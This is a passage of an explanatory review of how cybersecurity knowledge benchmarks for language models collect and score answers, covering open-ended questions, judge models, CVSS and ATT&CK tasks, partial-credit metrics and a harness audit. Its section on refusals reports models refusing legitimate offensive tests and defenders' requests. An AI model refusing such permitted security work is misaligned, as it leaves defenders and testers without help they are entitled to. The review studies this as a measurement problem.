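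The researchers then asked about the same facts without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might be asked where Oasis played its first gig, and also which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The leading models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer without reasoning first, and 11–12% with reasoning switched on.

These failure rates look high partly because a model was counted as knowing a fact only if it answered all four versions correctly in most of its attempts, so weakness in one direction was enough to fail. Without options, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. With options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models had evidently stored the connection and could use it when given options.

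Something similar probably happened in CTFKnow, although a fact about a band is much simpler than a working command. If so, current models' scores should drop less for this reason, because these models usually reason before answering, which the five models in CTFKnow were not built to do. In Calderon and colleagues' test, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of those that the model had apparently never stored.

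### Questions that need their options

Some questions no longer work as test items without their options. In the phishing example, the sign-in log is the best of four answers to "Which record would best show whose account the attacker has taken over?" Without the list, a model might propose the mailbox's forwarding rules or the company's register of devices, which are reasonable answers but don't match the answer key.

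Chandak and colleagues had people check questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and keep only those that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the questions. The remaining questions skewed toward science and engineering, where unique answers are more common.

Scores fell even on the remaining questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the models lost more than 20 points when they answered without options, and the best reached about 60%. Vague questions and multiple right answers therefore can't fully explain the gap, at least in science.

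Questions that have several good answers could explain much of the drop in CTFKnow scores when the options are removed. Ji and colleagues checked a sample of 323 items by hand to see whether the knowledge matched the write-up and whether the multiple-choice answer was right, and they found slight inaccuracies in only two. That is reassuring about the multiple-choice version, but a question can pass this check and still have several good answers without its options. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to leave out details of the original challenge, such as variable and function names. This stops a question from depending on one challenge, but it can also remove what a model would need to reach the exact answer in the key.

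One obvious remedy is to list every acceptable answer in the key, but that is a lot of work for people, and language models aren't yet reliable at it. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging whether a given answer was acceptable. When they wrote the acceptable answers themselves, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower on the simplest kind of task. Letting the models reason first closed or nearly closed that gap. Without reasoning, both had a large gap on code, the kind of task closest to writing security commands.

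### Marking free text with a judge model

Most open-ended benchmarks use a judge model, because human markers are slow and expensive. The judge can either grade an answer unaided or compare it with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues call the second method answer matching. It is usually easier, because the reference supplies the correct answer.

To measure how well each method works, they used Scott's π, which counts agreement beyond what chance would produce:

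π = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two markers who each pass half the answers would agree half the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, π is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

The researchers first tried the methods on a small model's answers to difficult mathematics problems, which a program can check. When judging these answers, DeepSeek-V3 reached a π of 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Even a very small model reached 0.97 with a reference answer. Multiple-choice results for the same problems had a π of only 0.26, mostly because the model being tested picked the right option on problems it couldn't solve without the options.

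On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the researchers compared the judge models with human markers. The best judges with a reference answer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Judges without one did worse, and over 80% of the errors made by the strongest of them were accepting wrong answers. The human markers also compared each answer with the reference, because few people know enough to mark such a wide range of subjects without one. Their agreement with the judge models therefore doesn't show that the reference answers are correct.

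When models answered in their own words instead of choosing from options, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up in Chandak and colleagues' ranking of 17 models, while several open models moved down. The researchers suggest this is because companies tune their commercial models for conversation, where users don't supply options.

Answer matching cost no more than multiple-choice testing, even though it adds a second model, because the tested models wrote more when they had options. They typically worked out an answer first, and if it wasn't on the list, they started again or went through the options one by one.

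CTFKnow also used a judge with a reference answer, but its rule was unusually strict. Ji and colleagues told the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, to accept an answer only if it would have exactly the same effect as the reference answer without modification. A command with one wrong character therefore scored zero, the same as an answer that showed no understanding. The rule suits their aim, since a faulty command doesn't capture a flag. But a person would see the error message and correct the command, so the score underestimates what a model that knows the method could do with a second try.

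GPT-4 Turbo marked its own answers as well as the other models', and it might have favoured its own. To check, Ji and colleagues had a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, mark the same answers. It accepted 55.26% of them, compared with 51.90% for GPT-4 Turbo. They take this as a sign that the marking was unbiased.

The check makes it unlikely that GPT-4 Turbo favored its own answers, but it has two weaknesses. The second judge marked only GPT-4 Turbo's answers, so that judge may be more lenient toward every model. Similar totals also don't mean that the judges accepted the same answers. In the mathematics test, one method put the small model's accuracy at about 50% and answer matching put it at about 52%, but their π values against the true results were 0.43 and 0.97, respectively. The two judges in CTFKnow disagreed on at least 67 of the 1,996 answers, and the actual number could be much higher.

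Judges with a reference answer probably also accept some bad answers. A model might give a vague answer, or list several possibilities so that one is more likely to match. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers know to be suspicious of a model that does well only when a judge grades it.

### Refusals that look like ignorance

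A model may also refuse a question that it could answer correctly. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many capture-the-flag questions are about how to break into something. Refusals are presumably more common without options, because writing out a command might give someone a usable attack, whereas choosing option B does not. The judge in CTFKnow could return only "correct" or "incorrect", so a refusal would have counted as a wrong answer.

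How a tester counts refusals can have a large effect on a score. Suppose a model faces 100 open-ended questions, gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and refuses 20. It scores 50% if refusals count as errors, or 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the tester leaves them out. The share of questions it could have answered correctly may be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and readers can see this only if the tester reports refusals separately.

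Refusals probably explain very little of the CTFKnow result. For GPT-4o, about 33 points of the gap remain after the correction for guessing, so refusals could explain the rest only if it had refused about a third of the questions while knowing the answers. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing, recorded only six refusals, one of them from GPT-4o, in 648 attempts to have models write or revise an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). It recorded none in the stages that involved finding weaknesses and choosing a plan. The testers ran the refused tasks again and did not count the refusals as failures of ability.

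Newer models may refuse more often. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5.4 refused two or three of every five legitimate offensive tests. Five runs is a very small sample, and each run tested a whole web application, so the figure can't be applied to single questions. But it is high enough that anyone repeating CTFKnow today would need to count refusals.

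Models also refuse legitimate requests from defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studies such requests from a real cyber-defence competition and criticises earlier safety benchmarks for treating every refusal as a good result. Scoring every refusal on an open-ended knowledge test as a gap in knowledge would be the opposite mistake.

### Other security tests without options

Three other security tests also have an open-ended part, but none of them allows as clean a comparison as CTFKnow.

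RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA Conference, ran the quiz that Sanchez describes. Language models wrote and screened the questions, and human experts removed the faulty ones. According to RSAC's *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition*, 279 people at the 2025 conference gave 2,439 answers, and 39 models took part. The full set had 625 questions on 21 topics. The people got nearly 33% of their answers wrong, and only three of the models did worse. Two were small, with about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the third was an old model, the first-generation Llama.

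The RSAC article reports that the models' accuracy drops substantially when the same questions come without options, but it gives no figure. RSAC's *Research Publications* lists *Know-It-All?*, a paper by the same team (Theocharis, Buescher and colleagues), but none of its results. RSAC's statement therefore supports the direction of CTFKnow's result but can't confirm its size.

RedSage-Bench has 240 open-ended questions alongside its 30,000 multiple-choice ones. Llama-3.3-70B judges each open-ended answer against a reference. It marks the answer true or false and scores its quality out of ten, with a maximum of three if the answer is false. In one example, a model explained a command at length but got one setting wrong, and the judge marked the answer false.

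The weaker models in *RedSage* got between 40% and 51% of the open-ended questions right. On the multiple-choice part, they scored between 71% and 80%, or about 62% to 74% after the correction for guessing. The two parts use different questions, so some of this gap may come from a difference in difficulty.

Comparing the models with each other is more useful, because they all answered the same questions within each part. One version of the RedSage model beat Qwen3-8B by nearly four points on multiple-choice questions but was only about level with it on open-ended ones. A second version, trained further on which answers people prefer, scored slightly lower than the first on multiple-choice questions but beat both other models on open-ended ones. Training can evidently improve one kind of score without improving the other.

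*SecBench* (2024) has far more open-ended questions, with 3,087 short-answer questions beside 44,823 multiple-choice ones. GPT-4o mini marked each short answer from 0 to 10 against a reference answer. A score of 60% here means six marks out of ten on average, so it isn't the share of answers that were right. Six of the 13 models scored as follows:

| Model | Multiple-choice, % right | Short-answer, % of marks |
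|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Turbo | 94.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 92.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 87.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 79.1 | 44.8 |

Models' scores differ more when the options are removed. The best and worst of the 13 models are 17 points apart on multiple-choice questions and 40 points apart on short answers. Qwen2-7B trails GPT-4o mini by one point with options and by more than 22 points without them.

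Some of that spread must come from the questions. About 63% of the short-answer questions test reasoning, against 9% of the multiple-choice ones. GPT-4o mini was also the judge, so it graded its own short answers. It scored slightly higher on them than Hunyuan-Turbo, which had beaten it by more than five points on the multiple-choice questions. SecBench reports that a manual check of a sample of the judge's marks found them fair, but not how often the judge and the human checkers agreed.

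At least one of SecBench's scores is probably wrong because of a fault in collecting or marking the answers. Llama-3-70B got 69% of the marks on the Chinese short-answer questions but only 21% on the English ones, where the much smaller Llama-3-8B got 73%. A large model trained mostly on English is very unlikely to know that much less in English than a smaller model from the same family. The low English score barely affects the model's overall score, because only about 80 of the short-answer questions are in English.

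## What is tested when the evidence comes with the question?

Questions that come with evidence test how well a model reads security material, such as a description of a vulnerability, a report on an attack or the output of a malware-analysis tool. The model has to classify the material, extract information from it or work out what it implies. Most of these questions also require background knowledge, so the scores reflect recall as well as reading.

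### The same statements with and without the evidence

In *SECURE*, Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without the evidence. They used 466 true-or-false statements about vulnerabilities published in 2024, after the models' training data ended. In one version, the model received the official CVE record with each statement. In the other, it received only the statement, and the right response was to say it couldn't tell.

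GPT-4 scored about 88% on both versions. GPT-3.5 scored 78.3% with the record but only 8.4% without it, and Llama3-70B scored 85.2% and 27.1%. Without the record, most mistakes came from agreeing with a statement the model couldn't check. A model that reads evidence well may therefore still make up an answer when it has none, and a test that always supplies the evidence can't reveal this.

Scores obtained with the record supplied also need correcting for guessing. With two possible answers, the earlier formula becomes *k* = 2*p* − 1, which turns GPT-4's 87.6% into about 75%. Some errors came from missed details. In one record, the vulnerability came from how a database library handled the keys in structured data. The statement to be judged had "values" in place of "keys", and all seven models accepted it as true.

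### What the test-setter has already done

In these questions, as in the phishing example, somebody has already found and selected the right evidence. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests that work too, with triage and search as separate tasks from writing the report. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), models taking the test must judge the relevance of 488 articles and follow leads through 55 web addresses.

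The evidence also has to be complete, and a short vulnerability description often isn't. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *CTIBench* that an accurate severity rating needs more information, such as technical documentation. The models they tested were fairly good at judging whether an attack works over a network, but worse at judging what access the attacker needs or how much data is at risk, probably because many descriptions leave this out. When that happens, a model loses marks for failing to guess information that the official raters had.

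Finally, each question needs a single correct answer that stays correct. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), a successor to CTIBench, includes only vulnerabilities for which the US National Vulnerability Database lists exactly one CWE type. It also draws questions from the current versions of public databases, so that the answer key reflects changes. The drawback is that scores from different dates may be based on different questions.

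### Matching a description to a catalogue

One common task is to map a CVE description to its CWE type. An AthenaBench example describes a WordPress plugin that is vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, an attack that tricks a signed-in user's browser into sending a request, and the answer is CWE-352. The description includes the weakness's name, so the model only has to supply its number. Other descriptions fit more than one type, which is probably why accuracy in CTIBench fell on the longest descriptions.

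GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all score between 71% and 72% on this task in AthenaBench, although GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4o on other tasks. GPT-4 Turbo had already scored 72% on the CTIBench version in 2024. This plateau suggests that some of the remaining errors come from the answer key. CWE has more than 900 entries, some of them closely related, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for a related entry, even if it is a reasonable answer. Experts could check this by reviewing the rejected answers, but neither paper reports such a review.

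Another task is to identify ATT&CK techniques. One CTIBench item describes Janicab, a program that spied on Mac users. It carried a valid Apple developer signature, recorded sound, took screenshots and scheduled itself to run again. The answer key lists four techniques, one for each behaviour. The prompt includes the full list of techniques, so the task resembles a multi-select question with very many options.

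AthenaBench simplifies the task by describing one technique at a time. In one scenario, an attacker stops a server's protection software and adds a working folder to its list of exclusions. The answer is T1562, the technique of impairing defences. Progress was fastest on this task, as these AthenaBench scores show:

| Model | Multiple-choice | CWE type | ATT&CK technique | Threat actor | Mitigations (F1) | Severity (distance) |
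|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.0 | 71.6 | 76.0 | 39.0 | 32.6 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 71.3 | 51.6 | 35.0 | 20.2 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4 | 78.7 | 63.1 | 35.8 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 81.4 | 60.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 11.1 | 70.1 |

The first four columns of scores give the share of right answers, but the last two use more lenient rules, so a reader can't compare all the columns directly. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios for several tasks, which may have raised its scores slightly. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, but the tests are still in use. *MiST* (2026), a September paper on training models for security, uses CTIBench, SECURE and AthenaBench as benchmarks.

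### When one attacker has several names

Security companies name attackers independently, so the Russian group APT29 is also known as Cozy Bear and Nobelium. A marking program that accepts only one name would reject correct answers that use another.

One CTIBench task asks models to identify the attackers described in 50 published reports, with the names of the attackers and their campaigns blanked out. For one report, the correct answer was CHRYSENE, and GPT-4 Turbo received full credit for answering OilRig, another name for the same group. For a second, the correct answer was MuddyWater, and the model answered APT35, a different group that also operates from Iran. CTIBench counts this answer as "plausible". For a third, the model wrongly named APT29 instead of the Chinese group APT41.

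A program makes these decisions by searching a network of names. It starts from the model's answer and follows links between aliases. If it reaches the name in the key, it marks the answer correct. Otherwise it searches again, also following links between related groups, and marks the answer plausible if it finds a match. GPT-4 Turbo scored 52% on correct answers alone and 86% with plausible ones included, so 17 of its 50 answers matched only in the second search.

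An answer earns alias credit by using another name for the correct group, but it can earn plausible credit by naming the wrong group. Plausible credit can also be very generous, because the search has no limit on the number of links. CTIBench describes plausible answers as suitable for reports that lack the detail to identify a group, but the search doesn't use the report. The 52% is therefore the better measure of attribution.

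Attribution depends heavily on memory, even when the question supplies a report. One AthenaBench item lists malware called VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS, and a model that has memorized their link to APT41 can answer without much analysis. In CTIBench, GPT-4 Turbo named the right group for 18 of 31 reports from before its training cut-off and for 8 of 19 later ones. The samples are small, but the difference is consistent with reliance on memory. AthenaBench doesn't mention giving credit for a group's aliases, so GPT-5's score of 39% may leave out some right answers.

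### Scoring severity by distance

CVSS rates a vulnerability's severity by combining eight judgements, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to do something first. The coded list of these judgements is called the vector, and a fixed formula turns it into a score from 0 to 10. In one AthenaBench item, a flaw lets an outsider run commands through a software project's automated workflow. According to the answer key, the attack works over a network, needs no account or user action, and does serious damage, which gives a score of 9.8.

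If a model gets everything right except that it thinks a user must act first, its vector is worth 8.8. Exact match would give it zero, but distance scoring treats the answer as one point off. CTIBench reports the average size of these misses, the mean absolute deviation (MAD). AthenaBench converts it to a percentage:

accuracy = 1 − MAD/7.7

The 7.7 is the difference between the highest and lowest severity scores in the data, 10 and 2.3. GPT-5's 85.4% therefore means its scores were off by about 1.1 points on average (0.146 × 7.7), not that it got 85% of the vectors right.

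The conversion makes weak answers look better than they are. A model that gave every vulnerability the same vector, worth 6.1, would never be off by more than 3.9 points, so it would score at least 49% without reading the questions.

Distance scoring penalises near misses only slightly, which is reasonable when a company would treat a 9.8 and a 9.5 alike. But it also doesn't penalise errors that cancel out. The formula gives equal weight to loss of secrecy, tampering with data and loss of service, so a model that mistakes a flaw that leaks data for one that crashes the system can get exactly the right score from the wrong vector. The CyberTeam benchmark (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*) exposes such mistakes because it has separate tasks for judgements such as attack vector and impact.

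SECURE uses the same measure but tests whether a model can remember and apply a formula, which an ordinary program does perfectly. The model must calculate the score from a finished vector, and GPT-4 was off by 0.81 points on average. CTIBench and AthenaBench use a program for this step, so their distances reflect only the model's judgements.

### Questions with several right answers

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, uses multi-select questions so that marking is automatic but guessing is hard. It has two sets of questions. The first has 609 questions about malware, based on reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs malware and records what it does. The second has 588 questions about 45 published threat reports. Llama models drafted most of the questions, and experts checked every one.

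As in CyberCertBench, a model earns credit only for choosing the exact set of right options. Models from 2025 scored 23–34% on malware questions and 43–53% on questions about threat reports shown as page images. Supplying the reports as text raised scores by 5 to 10 points. Random guessing explains very little of this performance. About 39% of the malware questions have a single right option out of nine, so a model that always picked one option at random would score 0.39 × 1/9, or 4.3%, on malware.

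Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not show the large gains they show in coding and mathematics. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained them to reason about security material. That is plausible, but the scoring could also hide some improvement, because a model scores zero whether it gets two or three options right out of four. The finding is dated, as it covers models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 but not GPT-5 or Claude 4.

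Some sandbox reports exceed 128,000 tokens, which limits the models that can be tested. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) left out the malware questions because its models were trained on texts of at most 8,000 tokens. Deason and colleagues cut the reports down to their most important fields, and no model's score changed significantly. However, the fields they kept included the sandbox's verdict, a threat score and a list of ATT&CK techniques, so the software had already done some of the analysis.

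### Partial credit for a set of answers

CyberSOCEval also reports the Jaccard index, the number of options that the answer and the key share, divided by the number that appear in either. Other tests use F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen options that are right) and recall (the share of right options that were chosen):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Suppose a question has five options and the key is {A, C, E}. The answer {A, C} shares two options with the key, and three appear in either set, so the Jaccard index is 2/3. Its precision is 1 and its recall 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.80. Some other answers compare as follows:

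| Answer | Exact match | Jaccard | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A, B, C, E | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Exact match gives no credit to an answer that contains any error. Precision does not penalize omissions, and recall does not penalize wrong additions. In the phishing example, a model that accused all forty recipients would have a recall of 1, although 39 of the accusations would be false. The Jaccard index and F1 give partial credit when an answer contains either kind of error, and F1 is the more lenient of the two.

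For a single question, F1 equals 2*J*/(1 + *J*), where *J* is the Jaccard index, so both measures always rank answers in the same order. However, their averages over many questions can rank models differently. A model that gets half its questions completely right and the other half completely wrong averages 0.50 on both. A model whose answers all score the same as {A, B, C, D} averages 0.40 on Jaccard and 0.57 on F1, so it ranks below the first model on Jaccard but above it on F1.

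Jaccard and F1 also give credit for selecting every option. If each threat-report question in CyberSOCEval has six options, as the paper assumes when calculating the score from guessing, a model that selected them all would average about 32% on Jaccard, 47% on F1 and 0.7% on exact match. A partial-credit score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from selecting every option.

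Limiting the number of answers prevents this but can cause another problem. In AthenaBench's mitigation task, the model reads an attack scenario and names the defences that ATT&CK recommends against it. The published prompt asks for exactly four. If only one is correct, a model that includes it still has a precision of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.40. However, in one published example, the correct answer and GPT-5's wrong answer each contain a single defence, so the number requested may vary to match the answer key. The prompt would then reveal how many defences to look for. In either case, GPT-5's score of 32.6% depends partly on the instructions.

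### When the model may look things up

Some tests let models consult references, as analysts do. The benchmark *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), first released as CTIArena, tested ten models with no references, with an ordinary text search, and with a search designed for each kind of task. When mapping a CVE to a CWE, the models averaged an F1 of 0.10 without references, 0.67 with ordinary search and 0.97 with the task-specific search. In the task-specific search, the model first rewrote the CVE description in the vocabulary of the CWE catalogue.

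GPT-5's score of 0.15 without references is suspiciously low, because the model gets 71.6% on what appears to be the same task in AthenaBench. Missing knowledge can't explain such a gap in one model, so the two tests probably differ in how the question is posed or the answer marked. The improvement from 0.67 to 0.97 is more reliable evidence that search quality matters.

Looking things up can also lower a score. When GPT-5 extracted ATT&CK techniques from report passages, its F1 fell from 0.83 without references to 0.74 with ordinary search, because it included irrelevant catalogue entries in its answers. Its F1 rose to 0.90 when it split the passage into separate behaviours and searched for each one.

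In AthenaBench, web search raised GPT-5's accuracy on threat actors from 39% to 63% and its F1 on mitigations from 32.6% to 51.9%, but added only 3.6 points on techniques. In the published mitigation example, the model cites the ATT&CK page for the technique it was asked about. The answer key also comes from ATT&CK, so the model had in effect looked up the answer. An analyst would do the same, but the gain reflects skill at searching more than at reasoning about defences.

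A model that reads poorly can still answer wrongly when the search returns the right evidence. In 100 cases that Cheng and colleagues examined, the strongest models scored 89% with the right evidence, and the weakest scored 61%. When the search returned the wrong evidence, GPT-5 scored 42% and Llama-3-8B scored 18%.

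## How much of a score comes from the way answers are collected and marked?

The way answers are collected and marked usually accounts for a few points of a score, but sometimes for nearly all of it. The best evidence on security tests is an audit that Berriche and colleagues published in September 2026. They ran ten models on eight benchmarks and looked for faults in the procedure that could change a score even if the model stayed the same. They found 15 kinds of fault, and every benchmark had at least two. In one case, correcting the settings raised a model's score from zero to 85.9%.

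The ten models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models that anyone can download, and four that their developers had trained further on security material. The audit divides testing into five stages: writing the questions and answer key, prompting the model, generating the response, extracting and scoring the answer, and combining the marks.

### Faulty questions and prompts

One RedSage-Bench question gives the size of a network packet's header (20 bytes) and contents (32 bytes) and asks for the total length. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the answer key lists 60, so a model that adds correctly is marked wrong.

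To find errors in the answer key, Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half the models with readable answers gave the same answer and it differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against official sources. It found that the key was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%), while in 653 the key was right and the models were wrong. The 23.8% applies only to questions on which many models had disagreed with the key. The 238 errors are about 0.5% of all the questions in the audit, though the true share could be higher because this method misses any error that the models share with the key.

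Some of the 238 also involve disagreements between authorities. For one vulnerability in CTIBench, the US National Vulnerability Database lists two severity ratings, its own and one from CISA. The answer key uses the database's own rating, but CISA's fits the description better, and the check counted the key as wrong.

SecEval's prompt instructs the model to "select the correct answers", but some questions are worded as if there is only one. On the 927 questions with several right answers, the models gave a single letter between 10% and 33% of the time. For example, when asked which controls would secure the connection between a mobile app and its servers, Google's Gemma-4 answered D. The correct answer was A and D, so it scored zero, though it would have earned some points under a partial-credit rule. The audit attributes these single-letter answers to the conflicting instructions, but a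 model may also answer D because it wrongly rules out A.

A prompt in CyberMetric lowered scores more. It ended with an instruction to reply in the format "ANSWER: X", with X standing for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied the X on 404 of 500 questions, and Foundation-Sec, one of the security models, returned nothing on 490. Their scores were 4% and 1%. With a clearer prompt and the audit's other standard settings, they scored 95.2% and 85.2%.

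### Responses that stop too early

A stop sequence is a piece of text that ends the model's response as soon as it appears. RedSage-Bench's released software uses a line break as its stop sequence, which works for a model that replies with one letter. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the first line break ended the response before it contained an answer, and the model scored 0%. It scored 85.9% after Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, let the response run long enough to finish and discarded the reasoning before looking for the answer.

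The fault doesn't affect the multiple-choice scores published in *RedSage*, because they come from a different scoring method that doesn't need a written response. It affects anyone who runs the released text-generating version on a model that reasons before answering.

SecEval's harness limited each answer to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The harness stored the error messages as answers, and a few letters in them happened to match the answer key, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

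A token limit that is only somewhat too low can produce a believable score, which is harder to catch than a score of 0.3%. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,319 school mathematics problems under different token limits. The model got 0.08% right with a limit of eight tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 51.55% looks like the score of a mediocre model, but 59.2% of the responses at that limit had been cut off. The share of responses that hit the limit is therefore worth reporting beside the score.

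### Finding the answer in the response

A complete response still has to be turned into an answer that the harness can compare with the key. In the phishing case, a model might write, "Lindqvist also signed in from abroad, but the attacker controls Mensah's account." A program that takes the first name it finds would wrongly record Lindqvist, while one that takes the last would correctly record Mensah. The reverse would happen if the model wrote, "Mensah's account, not Lindqvist's".

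Programs that extract answers from responses usually search for a series of typical phrasings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five patterns in order, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. It then uses GPT-4o mini to read the response, and GPT-4o mini's result takes precedence over the pattern match.

RedSage-Bench's software applies three extraction rules to the same responses, none of which is designated as official. The first requires the response to match the answer key exactly, the second requires only that it begin with the right answer, and the third searches for a pattern. Primus-Merged, a security model, often gave the right letter and then kept writing, so it scored 0.3% under the first rule and 80.0% under the second. The three scores were within two points of each other for five of the ten models, but differed by 24 to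 80 points for the other five. Verma found a similar result in mathematics, where three extraction rules gave scores from 54.59% to 90.37% on identical text.

For their own scores, Berriche and colleagues had GPT-5.4 identify each model's final answer and compare it with the key. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models tested, so they had Sonnet 4.6 re-mark the other nine models' answers on nearly all the tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. Human checkers found GPT-5.4's decision right in 113 of 120 cases chosen for their difficulty. These results are good evidence that GPT-5.4 can correctly identify what a model answered.

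### Unreadable answers

If the harness can't find an answer, it can drop the question, count it as wrong or guess. Dropping questions can badly distort a score. On CTIBench's task of matching vulnerabilities to CWE types, Gemma-4 produced only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The released software counted only readable answers, so it reported 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Neither figure is close to what the model could do, since it scored 70.9% under the audit's standard settings.

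The choice also matters in less extreme cases. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions and gives 60 readable answers, of which 48 are right, and 40 unreadable ones. Dropping the unreadable answers gives a score of 80%, and counting them as wrong gives 48%. Replacing each with a random option, as *ABCD* (2026) does when a model gives no answer, gives about 58%, because about ten of the 40 random choices will be right.

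Counting unreadable answers as wrong is the safest of the three, because a model can't raise its score by answering only easy questions. *Promptception* (2025) does this, but only after both a pattern search and a second model have failed to find an answer. The second attempt is important because some models produce more unreadable answers than others. In *ABCD*, the first extraction rule worked on over 95% of most models' responses but on only 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces.

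A strict rule would make sense in a test of whether a model's output can go straight into another program, where a missing space might break something. None of the eight benchmarks in the audit is meant to test that.

Errors from the earlier stages carry over when a harness combines scores. Gemma-4 scored 100% on the CWE task and 9.5% on SecEval, and the average of about 55% doesn't describe its performance on either. The CWE score leaves out unreadable answers but the SecEval score doesn't, and SecEval's confusing instructions also lowered its score. Under the standard settings, Gemma-4 scores 70.9% on the CWE task and 78.3% on SecEval, so it does worse on the task that had looked far easier.

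### Option probabilities and generated text

For multiple-choice questions, a harness can get the model's answer without extracting it from written text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the harness can end the prompt with "Answer:" and take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) points out that when a harness compares the probabilities of the answer letters, no answer can be lost in extraction and the settings for random word choice have no effect. But the model can't reason before it answers. The harness may also be choosing among letters that the model would rarely write first, for example if it would begin its reply with "Let" nine times out of ten. The researchers could not include GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 in this comparison because the hosted services they used for those models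 didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

The first two score columns below show results for both methods on RedSage-Bench, in per cent. The last column shows the average over the benchmark's five parts under the audit's standard settings, which use generated text, each model's own chat format and GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Model | Generated text, pattern search | Option probability | Generated text, standard settings |
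|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 87.3 |
| GPT-OSS | 25.5 | 26.7 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.3 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| Foundation-Sec | 78.2 | 74.4 | 75.4 |

For four of the eight models with both scores, the two methods differ by less than two points. But Qwen3.6 scores 40 points higher than Gemma-4 on generated text and 27 points lower on option probabilities, and the two models are almost level under the standard settings. Gemma evidently had the knowledge but didn't write its answers in a form the pattern search could recognize. Qwen probably scored low on option probabilities because it had to choose a letter before it could reason.

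Agreement between the two methods doesn't confirm that a score is right. Both put GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing, which was nearly 60 points too low. The audit didn't isolate which of the standard settings accounted for the difference.

Earlier studies also found that the two methods can disagree on individual questions. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the letter with the highest probability often differed from the one in the model's written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt. However, in a preliminary test of 51 models, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues found that scores from option probabilities rose with model size in much the same way as scores from written answers (*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, 2026). They still advise against using the methods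 interchangeably.

If answers are extracted correctly, generated text is the better predictor of how a model will serve users, because they read what it writes. Option probabilities suit models that have only been trained to continue text and don't reliably follow formatting instructions. Comparing models requires using the same method for all of them.

### What happened to the rankings

When Berriche and colleagues applied their standard settings to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on every benchmark. On MMLU's computer-security questions, all four security-specialised models fell three to seven places.

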